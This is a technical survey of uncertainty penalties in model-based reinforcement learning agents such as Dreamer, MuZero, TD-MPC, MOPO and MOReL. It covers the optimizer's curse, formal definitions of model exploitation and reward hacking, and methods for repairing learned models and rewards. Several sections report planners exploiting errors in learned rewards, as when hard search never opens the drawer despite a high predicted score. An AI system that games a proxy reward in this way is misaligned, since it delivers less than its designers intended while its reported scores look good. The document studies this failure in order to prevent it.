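# Pessimism about learned rewards and values in model-based agents

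## What Dreamer, MuZero, MOPO and MOReL learn, and where the objective sits

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error from a numerical signal called reward. A model-based agent also learns to predict what its actions lead to, and uses those predictions to choose or practise behaviour before trying it. Many such agents have a network output that predicts the reward, and usually another that predicts the return, which is the total reward still to come. A designer can evaluate both outputs in any situation the agent represents, and so can subtract a penalty from them where little evidence supports the prediction. Pessimism means choosing by these deliberately low estimates, which are meant to lie below the true return.

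The case for pessimism is that an agent that searches learned predictions for the highest score will favour predictions that are too high, and then get less reward than its model predicted. The effect of a penalty depends on the agent's design. Most of the evidence comes from five designs. Dreamer practises inside a learned simulation, MuZero searches a tree of possible moves, TD-MPC compares short action plans, and MOPO and MOReL learn from a fixed dataset.

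### Basic terms

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, write it as $M=(\mathcal{S},\mathcal{A},T,r,\mu_0,\gamma)$. Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions. The process starts in a state drawn from $\mu_0$. At each step the agent takes an action $a$ in state $s$, receives the reward $r(s,a)$, and moves to a next state drawn from $T(s'\mid s,a)$. The return is the sum of all rewards, each shrunk according to its distance in time:

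$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Recent versions of Dreamer set it to 0.997, so a reward 1,000 steps away is worth about 5 per cent as much as an immediate one. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the rule for choosing an action $a$ in state $s$, and the goal is to find a policy with the highest expected return. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when following $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$.

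An agent rarely has access to $T$ or $r$. The world model is the learned part that predicts what follows from the agent's actions. When observations are images, it works on a latent state, a compressed internal vector. The reward head is the network output that predicts immediate reward, and the value head is the output that predicts discounted future reward. Running the world model forward on its own predictions produces an imagined rollout, a sequence of predicted states and rewards. Here, a planner is any procedure that searches for high predicted return inside the world model, including training a policy on imagined rollouts.

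Value heads are trained by temporal-difference learning. The training target adds a few steps of reward to the head's own estimate for a later state, because waiting for the full return would take too long. An error in the head can therefore enter its future targets.

*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) makes the standard distinction between two kinds of uncertainty in predictions. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, such as a die roll. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or imperfect learning, and more data would reduce it. Researchers usually estimate epistemic uncertainty by training an ensemble, several networks that learn the same task from different initial weights, and measuring how much their predictions differ. The networks tend to agree where data were plentiful and disagree elsewhere. A single network that outputs a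 probability distribution does not provide this measure by itself. For example, DreamerV3's value head predicts a distribution of returns, but a wide distribution may only mean that the game is random.

An uncertainty penalty lowers the predicted reward in proportion to the estimated uncertainty, as in $\hat r(s,a)-\lambda u(s,a)$, where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $u$ the uncertainty and $\lambda$ a weight that the designer sets. Penalties matter most in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset. It cannot gather new experience to correct mistaken predictions outside the data support (the states and actions that the dataset covers).

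### Dreamer: practice in imagination

DreamerV3 consists of a world model, a critic (its value head) and an actor (its policy). In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) ran it on more than 150 tasks with one fixed configuration.

A training step begins with sequences from a replay buffer, which stores the agent's past experience. An encoder turns each observation into a vector $z_t$, and a recurrent network maintains a summary $h_t$ of what came before. Together, $z_t$ and $h_t$ form the latent state. Separate heads use this state to predict the reward, predict whether the episode continues, and reconstruct the observation. Another predictor estimates $z_t$ from $h_t$ alone. This predictor makes imagination possible because it can replace the encoder when there is no observation.

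The actor and critic then learn from imagined rollouts. Each begins at a latent state from the replayed data and runs to a horizon of 16 steps, with the actor choosing every action. The reward head scores each step, and the critic supplies an estimate of what lies beyond. Dreamer combines the two in the λ-return:

$$G_t=\hat r_t+\gamma\,\hat c_t\,\big[\lambda\,G_{t+1}+(1-\lambda)\,\hat v_t\big]$$

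Here $G_t$ is the λ-return at step $t$, $\hat r_t$ the predicted reward, $\hat c_t$ the predicted continuation flag and $\hat v_t$ the critic's estimate. $\lambda$ sets how soon the return relies on the critic, and is unrelated to the penalty weight $\lambda$ above. At the last imagined step, the λ-return is the critic's estimate. The critic learns to predict $G_t$, and it also learns, with a smaller weight, from replayed sequences with their recorded rewards. The actor makes an action more likely when its λ-return is above the critic's estimate and less likely when it is below. It also receives a bonus for keeping its choices varied.

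Hafner and colleagues note that, at the start of training, a randomly initialised reward head and critic can output large rewards that have no basis in experience, and learning stalls while the agent unlearns them. They prevent this by initialising the output weights of both to zero.

To act, DreamerV3 encodes the new observation, updates its latent state and samples an action from the actor, "without lookahead planning". It does not use the reward head or the critic at this stage. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this arrangement background planning.

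Dreamer 4 keeps the arrangement and changes nearly everything around it. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, built the world model from a transformer that generates video, and trained the agent for the game Minecraft entirely offline, on 2,541 hours of recorded human play. Training has three phases:

1. The world model learns to predict the video from past frames and actions.
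2. A reward head learns the recorded rewards, which are sparse yes-or-no marks for 20 tasks, and a policy head learns to copy the recorded actions.
3. The transformer stays frozen while the policy head and a new value head train on imagined rollouts.

In the last phase, the policy is penalized for drifting from a frozen copy of the imitation-trained policy. This keeps it near human behaviour, and so probably near the data, but the penalty includes no estimate of uncertainty. The policy update also uses only the sign of the advantage (the λ-return minus the value estimate). Adding an uncertainty penalty to the rewards would therefore affect that part of the update only where it changed the advantage's sign.

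Half the training mixture consists of sequences that accomplish a task. The team excluded that half from the world model's prediction loss "to avoid optimistic generations". The agent made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent of 1,000 one-hour episodes and obtained diamonds in 0.7 per cent. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds from offline data alone.

### MuZero: tree search at every move

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) describes DeepMind's MuZero, which is trained to predict only the quantities its search uses. It has no decoder to reconstruct observations. A representation function maps past observations to a latent state. A dynamics function takes a latent state and a candidate action and returns the next latent state and a predicted reward. A prediction function outputs a policy and a value for each latent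 state.

For a training step, MuZero takes a recorded trajectory, encodes its starting point and unrolls the model for five steps along the actions actually taken. At every step it compares three outputs with three targets. The reward head has to match the observed reward. The policy head has to match the move probabilities that the search produced at that point in the game. In Atari the value target is a sum of $n$ observed rewards $u$ plus a discounted value estimate $\nu$ from a later search,

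$$z_t=u_{t+1}+\gamma u_{t+2}+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}u_{t+n}+\gamma^n\nu_{t+n},$$

and in board games it is simply the final result.

MuZero chooses each action with Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible futures one simulated path at a time and uses all three of the model's heads. The policy head guides which branches the search tries. At the end of a path, the value head estimates the reward still to come, and the search adds the rewards predicted along the way and passes the total back up the branch. After 800 simulations in board games, or 50 in Atari, the agent samples its move in proportion to how often the search visited each option. MuZero still performed well in Atari when Schrittwieser and colleagues used a single simulation, which amounts to playing from the policy head alone.

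### TD-MPC: short plans with a value at the end

TD-MPC is designed for continuous control, such as moving the joints of a simulated robot. Hansen, Wang and Su (2022) introduced it in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* because long plans take a lot of computation and accurate models are hard to learn. Their agent plans a few steps ahead and uses a value head to estimate the return after those steps. It learns an encoder, a latent dynamics model, a reward head, an action-value head $Q$ and a policy.

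During training, the dynamics model learns to predict the latent state that the encoder will produce from the next observation. The reward head learns to match the recorded reward, and $Q$ learns from a temporal-difference target. In TD-MPC2, the 2024 successor, $Q$ is an ensemble of five networks. The target uses the lower value from two randomly chosen members to counter overestimation (*Think Fast, Plan Selectively*, 2026), so the standard design is mildly pessimistic about value.

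At each action step the agent samples candidate sequences $a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}$, some from its policy and the others from a Gaussian distribution. It rolls each through the latent dynamics and computes

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h R(z_h,a_h)+\gamma^H Q(z_H,a_H),$$

where $a_H$ comes from the policy. The Gaussian then shifts towards the sequences that scored well, and the cycle repeats. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) lists TD-MPC2's own settings as a horizon of three steps, 512 samples and six rounds. The agent carries out the first action of the resulting plan, observes what happened and plans again.

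### MOPO and MOReL: policies from a fixed dataset

MOPO and MOReL are offline agents that appeared in 2020. In MOPO, each member of an ensemble takes a state and an action and outputs a joint Gaussian distribution over the next state and reward, so reward prediction is part of the dynamics network. At each training step, MOPO picks states from the dataset, rolls the current policy forward a few steps in the learned model, and subtracts a penalty for uncertain dynamics from each predicted reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then updates the policy on a mixture of real and imagined steps. Yu and colleagues' proofs assume the reward function is known. In a footnote, they suggest treating an unknown reward as one more coordinate of the next state.

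Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) go further in *MOReL* and assume a known reward function throughout, adding that an unknown one "can also be learned from data". Their algorithm learns a dynamics model from the dataset and builds a detector for state-action pairs where it cannot guarantee the model's accuracy. It then constructs a modified decision process in which those pairs lead to a low-reward state that the agent cannot leave, and uses a planner to find a good policy for that process. The published version of MOReL therefore has no reward head, and its results are evidence about pessimism over dynamics. After training, MOPO and MOReL both act from the policy alone.

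| Agent | What it learns | Training targets | What it consults when acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | World model with reward, continuation and reconstruction heads; critic; actor | Recorded observations, rewards and episode ends; for the critic, mainly λ-returns from predicted rewards; for the actor, higher λ-returns | Encoder, recurrent state, actor |
| Dreamer 4 | Video world model; reward, value and policy heads | Recorded video and rewards; recorded actions, then imagined returns for the policy; λ-returns for the value head | World-model transformer, policy head |
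| MuZero | Latent dynamics; reward, value and policy heads | Observed rewards; observed rewards plus a later search value, or the final result; search visit counts | All three heads, inside tree search |
| TD-MPC | Encoder and latent dynamics; reward head; action-value head; policy | Next encoded latent state; recorded reward; temporal-difference target; high action value for the policy | Reward head and terminal value, with the policy proposing some plans |
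| MOPO | Ensemble predicting next state and reward; policy | Recorded next states and rewards; penalised imagined return for the policy | Policy |
| MOReL | Dynamics model; detector of unknown pairs; policy (reward function given) | Recorded next states; return in the modified process for the policy | Policy |

### The Dreamer, MuZero and TD-MPC lines in late 2026

Researchers still use both older and newer versions of the Dreamer design. According to Berger and colleagues, the recurrent world model of the earlier Dreamers remains a widely used baseline. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) uses an outside reproduction of Dreamer 4's world model, including its reward head. *Perception into Imagination* (November 2026) adds a spatial memory to Dreamer and still computes what it calls the usual Dreamer returns from predicted rewards and values.

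Faisal (2026) reported in *Ex-DeepMind Duo's Robot-Brain Startup Embo Raises $110 Million Seed* that two of Dreamer 4's creators, Danijar Hafner and Wilson Yan, have founded a robotics company called Embo. Embo (2026) says that its model will learn from internet video, practise motor skills in imagined scenarios and finish with reinforcement learning. This is close to how Dreamer 4 was trained, but for humanoid robots.

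TD-MPC's successor, Newt, trains one language-conditioned world model across hundreds of tasks and robot bodies, according to *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *EfficientTDMPC* (2026), which refines the planner's scoring, calls the whole TD-MPC family "MuZero-style" because its methods train the reward and value heads on latent states that the dynamics model has rolled forward, as well as on freshly encoded ones.

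DreamerV3 trains its reward head on latent states that the encoder built from real observations, but during imagination the head has to score states generated by the world model. This mismatch can cause reward errors. To address it, *Perception into Imagination* rolls the model forward along recorded actions and trains the reward head on the resulting states, with the recorded rewards as targets.

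### What "partly explicit objective" means

The reward head explicitly encodes part of such an agent's objective, the quantity its behaviour tends to increase. Anyone with access to the network can give this head a latent state, read the predicted reward, and lower it where an ensemble disagrees. An agent that consists of a policy alone has no comparable place to intervene. But the value head and the policy also encode much of the objective.

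If every step gave the same reward, then at a discount of 0.997 less than 5 per cent of the return would fall within Dreamer's 16 imagined steps, and the critic would have to estimate the rest. The imbalance is greater in Go, where the only reward comes with the final result, so a search in the middle of the game ranks moves almost entirely by value estimates.

An experiment in *Understanding the limits of latent world models* supports the same conclusion for TD-MPC2. It replaced the reward and value heads with the distance from a goal state and planned with the learned dynamics alone. On two balancing tasks, Pendulum and CartPole, the results were near random for plans of up to ten steps, and success required horizons of at least 20 to 50 steps. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the value head because it also replaced the reward. However, the unmodified agent succeeds at these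 tasks with three-step plans, and the learned value at the end of each plan is the most likely explanation for the difference.

How a penalty on the reward head affects the rest of the agent depends on how the agent learns values. Dreamer's critic learns mostly from predicted rewards, so a penalty applied during imagination affects the critic and, through it, the actor. TD-MPC's value head learns from recorded rewards, so a penalty applied only in the planner covers three steps and doesn't change the terminal value. MuZero falls between the two when it bootstraps, because its value targets then include estimates from earlier searches.

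Lowering a reward prediction in MuZero or TD-MPC can change the agent's next action. In a finished Dreamer agent, the same correction does not affect its behavior until the actor is retrained, because the actor chooses actions without using the reward head.

The output of a reward or value head is also easier to interpret than the latent state it takes as input. DreamerV3 can decode an imagined state into a picture, so a person can look at the scene that received a suspiciously high predicted reward. MuZero's latent states have no decoder and need not correspond to anything in the environment. A designer can see that the predicted reward is 0.9 but not what situation it belongs to, and would have to rely on a statistical signal such as ensemble disagreement to decide whether to trust it.

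## How planning exploits errors in a learned reward

A search for the highest predicted return favours predictions that are too high, even when the agent's predictions are right on average.

### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Suppose that every available plan has a true return of 0, and that the agent predicts each return with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. The predictions are correct on average, but the highest of 10 averages about 1.5, the highest of 100 about 2.5, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2. The plan with the highest prediction still has a true return of 0, so searching more plans only makes the agent overestimate its choice more.

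Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the highest. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $v_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $\hat v_i$ its estimate. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $k$ the option that is truly best. Then

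$$\hat v_{i^*}-v_{i^*}\;\ge\;\hat v_k-v_k,$$

because $\hat v_{i^*}\ge\hat v_k$ and $v_{i^*}\le v_k$. If the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side averages to zero, so the average error on the chosen option cannot be negative.

The effect shrinks when the options' true values differ. For three equally good options, the average overestimate is 0.85 standard deviations. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. Positively correlated errors also reduce the overestimate, and an error shared equally by all the options doesn't affect the choice.

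Overestimation does no harm when all the plans are equally good. It does harm when it leads the agent to pass over a better plan, which is likely if some predictions are much less reliable than others. Suppose the 1,000 worthless plans are joined by one plan that is worth 2, and the error in its prediction has a standard deviation of only 0.1. The planner will almost always pick a worthless plan, because the highest prediction among them is about 3.2. Subtracting twice the standard deviation of the error from each prediction lowers that figure to about 1.2 and the good plan's to about 1.8, so the planner picks the good plan more than nine times out of ten.

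Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that combines each estimate with a prior expectation and gives noisier estimates less weight. If all the plans had the same prior and the same uncertainty, this would correct the expected return but leave the choice of plan unchanged. Similarly, an uncertainty penalty can improve decisions only if it is larger for less reliable predictions.

### Errors in the reward, the dynamics and the value

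For a plan of $H$ steps in a deterministic environment, let $\hat s_h$ be the states that the world model predicts and $s_h$ the states that the same actions would really produce. The predicted return minus the true return is then

$$\sum_{h<H}\gamma^h\big[\hat r(\hat s_h,a_h)-r(\hat s_h,a_h)\big]+\sum_{h<H}\gamma^h\big[r(\hat s_h,a_h)-r(s_h,a_h)\big]+\gamma^H\big[\hat V(\hat s_H)-V(s_H)\big].$$

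The first sum is the reward head's error. The second sum comes from errors in the dynamics model, since even a perfect reward function gives the wrong reward when the predicted state will not occur. The last term is the error in the estimated value beyond the horizon, which can come from the value head or from a wrongly predicted final state. For example, when a robot arm has to open a drawer, the reward head might give a high score for hovering near the handle, the dynamics model might predict that the hand can pass through the front of the drawer, or the value head might overrate the position in which the plan ends.

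A world model can be accurate almost everywhere and still get the return wrong. *Events, Not Pixels* (2026) replaced imagined transitions with real ones in three families of world models for Atari games. Errors in the return were concentrated where a reward arrived or the game ended, including when each model's own reward head supplied the rewards. Around one reward in Seaquest, replacing three transitions removed almost all the error, while replacing three random ones removed little.

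A good dynamics model does not protect a planner from a bad objective. In the agents that *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) examined, predictions stayed informative for at least 75 steps, and the planner used only 25. But the planner minimised a distance between latent states, and far from the goal this stopped tracking the true distance, so moving away from the goal could improve a plan's score. In DreamerV3, dynamics and reward errors can occur together. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, by Liu, Peng and colleagues, shows an imagined rollout in which the predicted states and rewards both diverge from the real ones.

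### How gradients, sampling and tree search find errors

Gradient-based planners calculate how the predicted return would change with each action, then adjust the whole plan to increase it. They can therefore find errors that random samples would miss, although they may stop at a nearby peak. This suggests that they should exploit a model more than sampling-based planners do, but the evidence is weak. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared the predicted and received returns of both kinds of planner. All the planners overestimated their returns by similar amounts, from 2.05 to 2.19 for the shortest plans and from 2.41 to 2.56 for the longest. The purely gradient-based planner was the most optimistic on longer plans, but only by a small margin. Much of the shared optimism probably came from the value head, which was deliberately trained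 to fit the upper end of the returns.

Sampling planners score many action sequences and favour the highest-scoring ones. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) measured the effect of this selection when the reward is learned from pairwise comparisons of behaviour. Their planner sampled 256 plans of 20 steps around the behaviour of a policy trained by imitation. It weighted each plan by $\exp(\hat J/\lambda)$, where $\hat J$ is the predicted return, and carried out the first action of the weighted average. A lower temperature $\lambda$ puts more weight on the top-scoring plans, so the planner optimises the predicted return more strongly. The planner used the true simulator in place of learned dynamics and had no value head, so the learned reward was the only source of prediction error.

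On a simulated running robot, harder search with a learned reward cut the true return from 480 to 262, while harder search with the true reward raised it from 884 to 980. On a drawer-opening task with a reward learned from 300 human comparisons, the imitation policy alone scored 898 and always opened the drawer. Gentle search also opened it in all 20 runs, but hard search never did and scored 216. Hard search with a learned reward did help on a window-opening task.

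The usual check on a learned reward did not reveal these failures. The human-trained reward agreed with 97 per cent of the comparisons that Bakshi and Bose held out from training. Their control experiments suggest that the problem came from the 55 pairs that the person could not tell apart, because the planner has to rank many similar plans. Another drawer reward, trained on 500 synthetic comparisons, had a held-out accuracy of 88 per cent, but its correlation with the true return was only 0.07 over the planner's own candidates.

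Bakshi and Bose also prove that the true gain from selection can fall short of the predicted gain by at most $\sigma_e s$, where $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the reward model's error across the candidates and $s$ measures how far the planner's weights depart from equal weighting. For a planner that keeps only the best of $N$ plans, $s=\sqrt{N-1}$, so the limit for 256 plans is about $16\sigma_e$. The worst case occurs when nearly all the error is in one plan's predicted reward and the planner picks that plan. Independent normal errors would give a shortfall of only about $2.8\sigma_e$.

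Planners such as TD-MPC's then sample again around their best candidates, which can take them further from the data. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) derives an error bound for a planner's initial candidates when they resemble the training data, but notes that the bound no longer applies directly once the planner refits its sampling distribution. Dreamer's actor training also selects by sampling. It makes imagined actions with high returns more likely, and this change stays in the policy after planning has finished.

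Tree search selects a move at every branching point. A tree with 10 moves at each of three steps has 1,000 end points. If their true values are all 0 and the value head's errors are independent, the highest-scoring line again looks worth about 3.2. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, mentions an article its author co-wrote on this kind of overestimation in multilevel decision trees.

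MuZero's search should be less vulnerable than one that takes the highest estimate, because it scores a move by averaging the simulations that passed through it. A high estimate also attracts more simulations, which add estimates of later positions to the average. These dilute an error confined to one position, but not an error shared by a whole branch. In two-player games the search also chooses the opponent's replies, which favours underestimates of the player's own prospects and offsets some of the upward bias.

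### When a wrong model reverses the ranking of policies

An overestimate matters most when it makes a worse policy look better. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, build their definition of model exploitation on such reversals. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under dynamics $T$. Two dynamics models $T$ and $T'$ are exploitable on a set of policies if the set contains $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

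$$J_T(\pi)>J_T(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi')>J_{T'}(\pi).$$

If $T$ is the environment and $T'$ the world model, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ looks like an improvement but is a loss.

The definition follows the one for reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which holds the dynamics fixed and compares two reward functions. In the paper's example, a robot can clean three rooms that are equally valuable to its owner. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the other two clean, so this reward function and the owner's are hackable. If the reward counts two of the three rooms, no such reversal is possible.

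Such harmless simplifications disappear once the set of policies is large. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that two dynamics models are exploitable on any set that contains some policy and all policies with sufficiently similar action probabilities, unless the models rank all the policies in the set identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The theorem also covers pairs of reward functions, a case that Skalse and colleagues had already established with a different proof.

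The proof compares the directions in which a small change of policy raises the return fastest under each model. If the directions match at every policy, the models must rank all policies alike. If they differ at some policy, a small change to that policy raises the return under one model and lowers it under the other, so the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not prevent this, because each of those sets also contains some policy together with all policies close to it.

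These results show that a reversed pair exists, but not that a planner will find it or that the loss will be large. They also assume finitely many states and actions, so they do not apply directly to continuous latent states. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a more practical threshold, under which reward hacking occurs when optimising a reasonable proxy gives less true reward than a base policy would have earned. Hard search in the drawer experiment fell below that threshold, scoring 216 against the imitation policy's 898.

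### Why reward errors and dynamics errors differ

The return of a policy is a weighted sum of rewards,

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,F^\pi_T(s,a),$$

where $F^\pi_T(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ under dynamics $T$. The return is linear in the reward $R$: averaging two reward functions averages their returns. This makes the effect of a reward penalty easy to calculate. Inside a fixed world model, subtracting $\lambda u(s,a)$ from each reward lowers a policy's return by exactly $\lambda$ times the discounted uncertainty along its path.

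The return is nonlinear in the transition probabilities because they multiply across steps. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends in a state, stays there with probability $p$ at each step, and receives no reward after leaving. Its expected return is $1/(1-\gamma p)$. At $\gamma=0.9$, this is 10 for $p=1$ and 1 for $p=0$. At $p=0.5$ it is about 1.8, far below 5.5, the average of those two returns.

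Despite this difference, every case of exploitation has a counterpart in reward hacking. If wrong dynamics make $\pi'$ look better than $\pi$, a wrong reward can produce the same reversal under the true dynamics. One such reward equals the visit counts of $\pi'$ minus those of $\pi$.

Some errors in a learned reward can reverse the ranking of two policies when no error in the dynamics could. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives the example of a true reward that is positive only for action 1 and a false one that is positive only for action 2. The false reward reverses the ranking of "always take action 1" and "always take action 2". No error in the dynamics could reverse it, because under the true reward each policy's return is the same wherever its actions lead. Evidence that the dynamics are accurate therefore cannot rule out a reversal caused by the reward head.

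Skalse and colleagues proved that, on a finite set of policies, any reward function can be paired with a harmless alternative that ranks the policies differently without reversing any pair or making them all equal. The 2026 paper fills a small gap in the conditions by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. It also shows that the guarantee does not extend to dynamics.

The counterexample has two states and a reward for taking the right action in each. The three policies take the right action in both states, one state or neither. Every dynamics model ranks these policies the same way, so no harmless model can rank them differently. This negative result is limited, because no error in the dynamics can mislead a planner about those three policies. It is an open question whether any simple condition guarantees harmless models on finite sets of policies.

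### How far ahead an imperfect model is safe

Ruling out every reversal is impractical, but small ones may not matter. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two models $\varepsilon$-exploitable if they disagree about a pair of policies by more than $\varepsilon$ on both sides. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest total variation distance between the models' next-state distributions (the most probability that one model places differently from the other). No such disagreement is possible while the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most

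$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

The proof starts from a bound by Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. With $h=1/(1-\gamma)$ and identical rewards, the returns of any one policy under the two models differ by at most

$$B=h-\frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}.$$

If one model preferred the first policy by more than $\varepsilon$ and the other preferred the second by more than $\varepsilon$, the differences between the models' values for the two policies would add up to more than $2\varepsilon$. Each difference is at most $B$, so this is impossible when $B\le\varepsilon$. Solving $B=\varepsilon$ for $h$ gives the safe horizon. Some pairs of models reach this limit exactly, so no general formula can guarantee a longer safe horizon. A rougher rule is to keep the effective horizon below $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$.

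With $\delta=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Dreamer's discount of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of 333 steps, and its 16-step rollouts do not shorten this because the critic estimates the return beyond them. At that horizon, the guarantee requires $\delta$ to stay below about 0.0003 for every state and action, even if the designer tolerates reversals worth a tenth of the maximum return. Reversals in typical cases can be much smaller than the guaranteed bound. In one example from the paper, the largest reversal was 0.66, while the formula's bound was 8.79.

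If the dynamics are exact and the reward head is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon_R$, the error in any return is at most $\varepsilon_R/(1-\gamma)$, because returns are linear in rewards. This limit grows in proportion to the horizon, whereas the limit for a small dynamics error grows roughly with the square of the horizon. At Dreamer's discount and the same tolerance, a reward error of up to 0.1 per step would be acceptable. But the reward error must stay within $\varepsilon_R$ for every state and action, and training on recorded rewards doesn't guarantee this outside the data support.

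### Repairing the model with preferences

A designer can also try to correct the predictions that a planner exploits. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) asks people which of two imagined transitions is more realistic, then fine-tunes the world model to make the preferred transition more likely than the other. It draws more of its questions from states where an ensemble of world models disagrees. If people were instead asked which rollout does better at a maze, they might prefer one that passes through a wall because it reaches the goal sooner, and training on that answer would reinforce the error.

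In 10-by-10 mazes, RENEW used 1,600 comparisons to raise the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6 to 97.2 per cent. The same number of comparisons from uniformly chosen states raised it to 93.2 per cent. On the puzzle game Sokoban, RENEW improved the pretrained model, while comparisons from uniformly chosen states made it worse.

The evidence for RENEW is preliminary. A program with access to the true dynamics answered the questions in place of people, and all the environments were small. The experiments measured prediction error and uncertainty, not the return of an agent that plans in the repaired model. RENEW repairs only the dynamics, so any error in a reward head remains.

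Feedback can also correct a learned reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that a policy optimised for its repaired reward does at least as well as a reference policy. In the drawer task, Bakshi and Bose drew half of their 500 synthetic comparisons from the planner's own trajectories. Hard search then scored 834, compared with 504 when all the comparisons came from the original data.

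## MOPO and MOReL: penalising uncertain dynamics through the reward

MOPO and MOReL both handle unreliable dynamics by changing the rewards in imagined rollouts. Each method has a proof that the altered return is a cautious estimate of the true return if the agent knows the reward function.

### MOPO's lower bound on the true return

Let $T$ be the environment's dynamics and $\hat T$ the learned dynamics, and suppose that both processes have the same reward function $r$. As before, $J_T(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under $T$, and $F^\pi_{\hat T}(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times that $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ under $\hat T$. Yu and colleagues begin with the effect of a single wrong prediction:

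$$G^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat T(s,a)}\big[V^\pi(s')\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(s,a)}\big[V^\pi(s')\big].$$

Here $V^\pi$ is the policy's true value function, so $G^\pi$ is the amount by which the model overrates the next state. The telescoping lemma adds these amounts up along the rollout:

$$J_{\hat T}(\pi)-J_T(\pi)=\gamma\sum_{s,a}F^\pi_{\hat T}(s,a)\,G^\pi(s,a).$$

To prove the lemma, let $W_j$ be the expected return of a policy that spends its first $j$ steps in the learned model and the rest in the real environment. Then $W_0$ is the true return, and $W_j$ approaches the model's return as $j$ grows. $W_{j+1}$ and $W_j$ differ in only one transition, so $W_{j+1} - W_j$ is $\gamma^{j+1}$ times the average of $G^\pi$ at step $j$. Adding these differences over all $j$ cancels the intermediate terms and gives the lemma.

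The agent cannot compute $G^\pi$, because it doesn't know $V^\pi$. But if rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, values lie between 0 and $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The size of $G^\pi$ is then at most $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ times the total variation distance between $\hat T(s,a)$ and $T(s,a)$. Yu and colleagues call a function $u(s,a)$ an admissible error estimator if it is at least as large as that distance for every state and action. With such a function, they define the penalised reward

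$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda u(s,a),\qquad \lambda=\frac{\gamma\, r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Let $\tilde J(\pi)$ be the return of $\pi$ in the learned model with this reward. By the lemma, $J_T(\pi)\ge\tilde J(\pi)$ for every policy. MOPO looks for the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest $\tilde J$, and Theorem 4.4 states how good that policy must be:

$$J_T(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\max_\pi\big[J_T(\pi)-2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\big],\qquad \epsilon_u(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}F^\pi_{\hat T}(s,a)\,u(s,a).$$

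The proof is a chain that holds for any policy $\pi$:

$$J_T(\hat\pi)\ge\tilde J(\hat\pi)\ge\tilde J(\pi)=J_{\hat T}(\pi)-\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)\ge J_T(\pi)-2\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi).$$

The factor of 2 appears because the penalty lowers a good policy's score, and the model may also underestimate its return by up to the same amount. Suppose the best policy has a return of 100 and total penalties of 10. MOPO's policy then has a return of at least 80. If another policy has a return of 90 and total penalties of 1, the guarantee rises to 88. The model should be accurate along the paths in the dataset, so the theorem also suggests that MOPO will do about as well as the policy that collected the data.

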